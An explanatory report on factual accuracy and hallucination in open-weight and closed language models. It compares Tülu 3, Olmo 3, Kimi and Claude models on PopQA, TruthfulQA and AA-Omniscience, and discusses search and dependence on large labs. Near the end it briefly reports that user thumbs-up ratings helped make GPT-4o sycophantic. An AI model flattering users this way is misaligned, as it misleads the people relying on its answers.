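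Post-training hardly changed Tülu 3's PopQA scores. Olmo 3's scores rose by 3.9 points with DPO at both model sizes, then fell during reinforcement learning, by 5.1 points for the larger model. Ai2 later extended the larger model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Its PopQA score fell to 30.9, while its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. PopQA scores typically vary by only about 0.2 points when Ai2 repeats the test, so chance doesn't explain these changes.

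The gain from DPO may not mean that Olmo 3 recalled more facts. Ai2 scored PopQA by checking whether the response contained the correct answer, so a longer response that mentions several possibilities is more likely to be marked correct. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on pairs of answers from a large and a small model, as they did here, tends to make a model's responses longer.

Neither test measures how often the models made things up, because PopQA gives zero for both a wrong name and "I don't know", and Ai2 used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Ai2 also aimed its reinforcement learning at other skills, mainly mathematics, programming and following instructions. The results from these two recipes therefore show what happens to accuracy when a team trains for general ability, but not how much a recipe aimed at facts would improve it.

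Ai2 matched Meta's own post-training of the same base models. Tülu 3 70B scored 46.5 on PopQA and 67.6 on TruthfulQA, compared with 46.4 and 66.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The 8-billion-parameter versions were level on TruthfulQA, but Tülu 3 led by 29.1 to 20.2 on PopQA. By Lambert's estimates, Meta spent at least tens of times as much as Ai2. The comparison somewhat favours Ai2 because Ai2 used both tests to guide development. Some low scores may also reflect a model's failure to follow the answer format rather than missing knowledge.

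### Adapting a model that is already post-trained

A group that adapts a finished model can spend its whole budget on accuracy. Most experiments with fact-checking rewards took this approach, and they reduced errors largely by teaching models to leave out claims or decline questions they would have got wrong.

Adapting a model can also undo some of what its first developer achieved. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, using human preferences. In Ai2's tests, the new model's win rate on the helpfulness test AlpacaEval rose from 33.4% to 66.1%, but its PopQA score fell from 46.4 to 36.4 and its TruthfulQA score from 66.8 to 62.6. It also became worse at following precise instructions, so part of the drop on PopQA may come from how it formatted its answers. A small group that measured only how much people or judges liked the answers would have missed the decline.

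Copying a stronger model's answers also helps less when a model is already good. Ettinger and colleagues found that more supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's worked reasoning made Olmo 3 worse. The same answers helped only when the researchers paired them with much weaker answers for DPO.

### Open-weight and closed models on factual questions

A comparison of factual accuracy has to separate how much a model can recall from how often it guesses. On SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, the research group Epoch AI used to give models only the question and count the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so Haiku's low score was partly due to how rarely it answered. Since August 2026, the prompt has included a statement that wrong answers are not penalized, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The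 average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and the test now mainly measures recall.

The change also matters to groups that run models without training them. A short instruction made cautious models guess, so prompt wording is one of the easiest things to test before using a model for factual work.

Artificial Analysis reports knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out one right answer.

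In late 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and an overall score of 67. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model got 12% wrong. The same subtraction gives the error rates of two open-weight models from Moonshot AI, though their results come from the original version of the test. Each row shows results per 100 questions.

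| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026, open-weight) | 33 | 26 | 41 | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, open-weight) | 46 | 28 | 26 | 51% | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026, closed, v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the three but gives by far the fewest wrong answers, because there are few questions it can't answer. Likewise, the hallucination rate rose sharply from K2.6 to K3, but the number of wrong answers increased only from 26 to 28. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are the better measure for a user who wants to know how often a model will mislead them. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer, because it shows how the model behaves on questions it can't answer.

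The comparison between K3 and Fable 5.2 isn't exact. Fable 5.2 is newer, and version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. K3 would probably have scored lower on that version too. Moonshot AI has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Closed models were also ahead in April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported overall scores on its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark of −10 to +6 for leading open-weight models and +20 to +33 for leading closed ones. The gap was mainly in knowledge. On the spring leaderboard, a closed model had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but the open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest hallucination rate of all the models, at 25%.

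### How far behind is that in months?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag in general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on an index of overall progress. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

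The lag on facts seems to be at least as long. When Artificial Analysis launched its knowledge benchmark in November 2025, the best closed models scored slightly above 0. Kimi K2.6 scored +6 five months later. Kimi K3 scored +18 in July, below the +20 to +33 that leading closed models had scored 11 weeks earlier. These few scores suggest a lag of about three to five months, but it could be longer.

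Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, since developers can tune their models to the published questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Such tuning doesn't seem to affect the knowledge benchmark. Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of the original questions, and across 86 models the average scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points.

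### Size and training

Tülu 3 provides the clearest evidence of the effect of model size, because Ai2 used nearly the same recipe at each size. On PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.4 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter one. No stage of post-training moved either model's score by more than 2.3 points, so recall depended mostly on the base model. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to misconceptions, the larger model scored 12.6 points higher. Preference training with DPO added about as much at 70 billion parameters, so size and preference training mattered about equally.

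The Kimi models show a similar pattern. K2.5 and K2.6 both have about a trillion parameters, so the drop in hallucination rate from 65% to 39% must have come from training. Artificial Analysis (2026) described this drop as the main reason for K2.6's overall score. K3 is nearly three times as large as K2.6 and its accuracy was 13 points higher, but it guessed more often on questions it couldn't answer correctly. Moonshot AI also made other changes between K2.6 and K3, so size may not account for all 13 points.

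Small models can learn to decline questions they can't answer, which large models don't do automatically. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better overall score than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. By late 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest on the leaderboard. A model that small can't store much, so it presumably declines most of the questions. If it answered 10% of them correctly, it would get about 7 of every 100 wrong and decline or partly answer the other 83.

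The table of scores allows a rough estimate of what better post-training could do for an open-weight model. Fable 5.2 scores 49 points higher overall than K3, with 33 of those points coming from more right answers and 16 from fewer wrong ones. Even if K3 declined every question it now gets wrong, its score would rise only from 18 to 46, closing 28 of the 49 points. Closing the other 21 would take more knowledge, which comes mainly from a larger or better base model, or from search.

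Groups outside the large companies do reasonably well at the model sizes they can afford. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 30.9 on PopQA, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B (30.7) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (30.2). Ai2's older Olmo 2 32B scored higher than all three, at 37.2. Olmo 3.1 trailed Qwen3 on difficult science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. Ettinger and colleagues think the smaller Qwen3 models do better on knowledge tests mainly because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model, and a small group has no such model of its own.

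That also limits what we can infer about small groups from the success of open-weight models. The best ones come from companies such as Moonshot AI, Amazon and DeepSeek, which can pay for huge pretraining runs. Kimi K3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. A three-month lag for such models shows how soon a small group can download a good model, but not what it could build itself.

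### What search adds

Search lets a small model use facts it hasn't stored. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved documents raised the share of right answers by about 6 percentage points before training with the truthfulness reward and by about 13 points after it.

The 13-point gain is not far below the 17 points that Tülu 3 gained on PopQA with a model almost nine times larger, although the tests differ. Search is also much cheaper. At $1 per thousand searches, one search per question adds a tenth of a cent, plus the cost of reading the results. However, even with the documents, the trained model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

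A model also needs some knowledge to search well, so gaps in a small model's knowledge can lead to poor answers even when it has a search tool. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP". A model that hasn't learned that this stands for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

Ai2 taught Olmo 3 Instruct to search using recorded examples. About 6,600 show an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 using Google search and reading web pages, and another 22,600 show an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini searching scientific papers. A group that adapts Olmo 3 can reuse these examples for free, but Ai2 needed a large lab's models to make them.

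### Does it matter that open groups depend on large labs?

As in the search examples, even the most open projects rely on other developers' models. Tülu 3 started from Meta's base models, and Ai2 used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write many of its training examples. For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained its own base model but took worked reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1, preference pairs from two Qwen3 models and further judgements from GPT-4.1. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. When one of these models repeats a false claim, outsiders usually can't trace it to the data or the reward that produced it.

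Companies can also attach conditions to their weights, and Lambert (2026) lists several in *Open Language Models*. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models mostly have permissive licences, but a business that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, though Gemma 4 has a permissive licence. Few small groups will reach such revenue limits, and courts haven't tested many of these terms.

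Closed labs also have feedback from their users, which they don't share. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on this feedback could help them pull ahead of open-weight models. The advantage is less clear for factual accuracy. OpenAI's users flagged errors in GPT-4, but their thumbs-up ratings also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

A hospital or newspaper that wants accurate answers today can download an open model, test it on questions from its own work, and keep using it even if the developer never releases another. It can count the model's errors without knowing how the developer trained it. Lambert's reasons for building open models are mostly scientific understanding, safety and sharing the benefits of AI, which a user may value but doesn't need for an accurate answer. Interconnects argues that the cost of a task drops sharply once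 an open model with a permissive licence can do it, even though the best closed models remain ahead.

The argument is weaker over several years. A downloaded model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, so its owner eventually needs search or a newer model. The supply of newer models depends on companies and governments. Mozilla reports that within six weeks in the summer of 2026, a major American lab returned to releasing open weights, and the US government considered a ban but decided against it.

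Depending on the large companies is also a bigger problem where they have little reason to do the work. Mozilla's example is te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has been building its own speech models for it. Such a group can't count on an open-weight model catching up in three months, because the closed models may never cover its subject well. It has to collect the facts and the feedback itself, even if it starts from someone else's weights.
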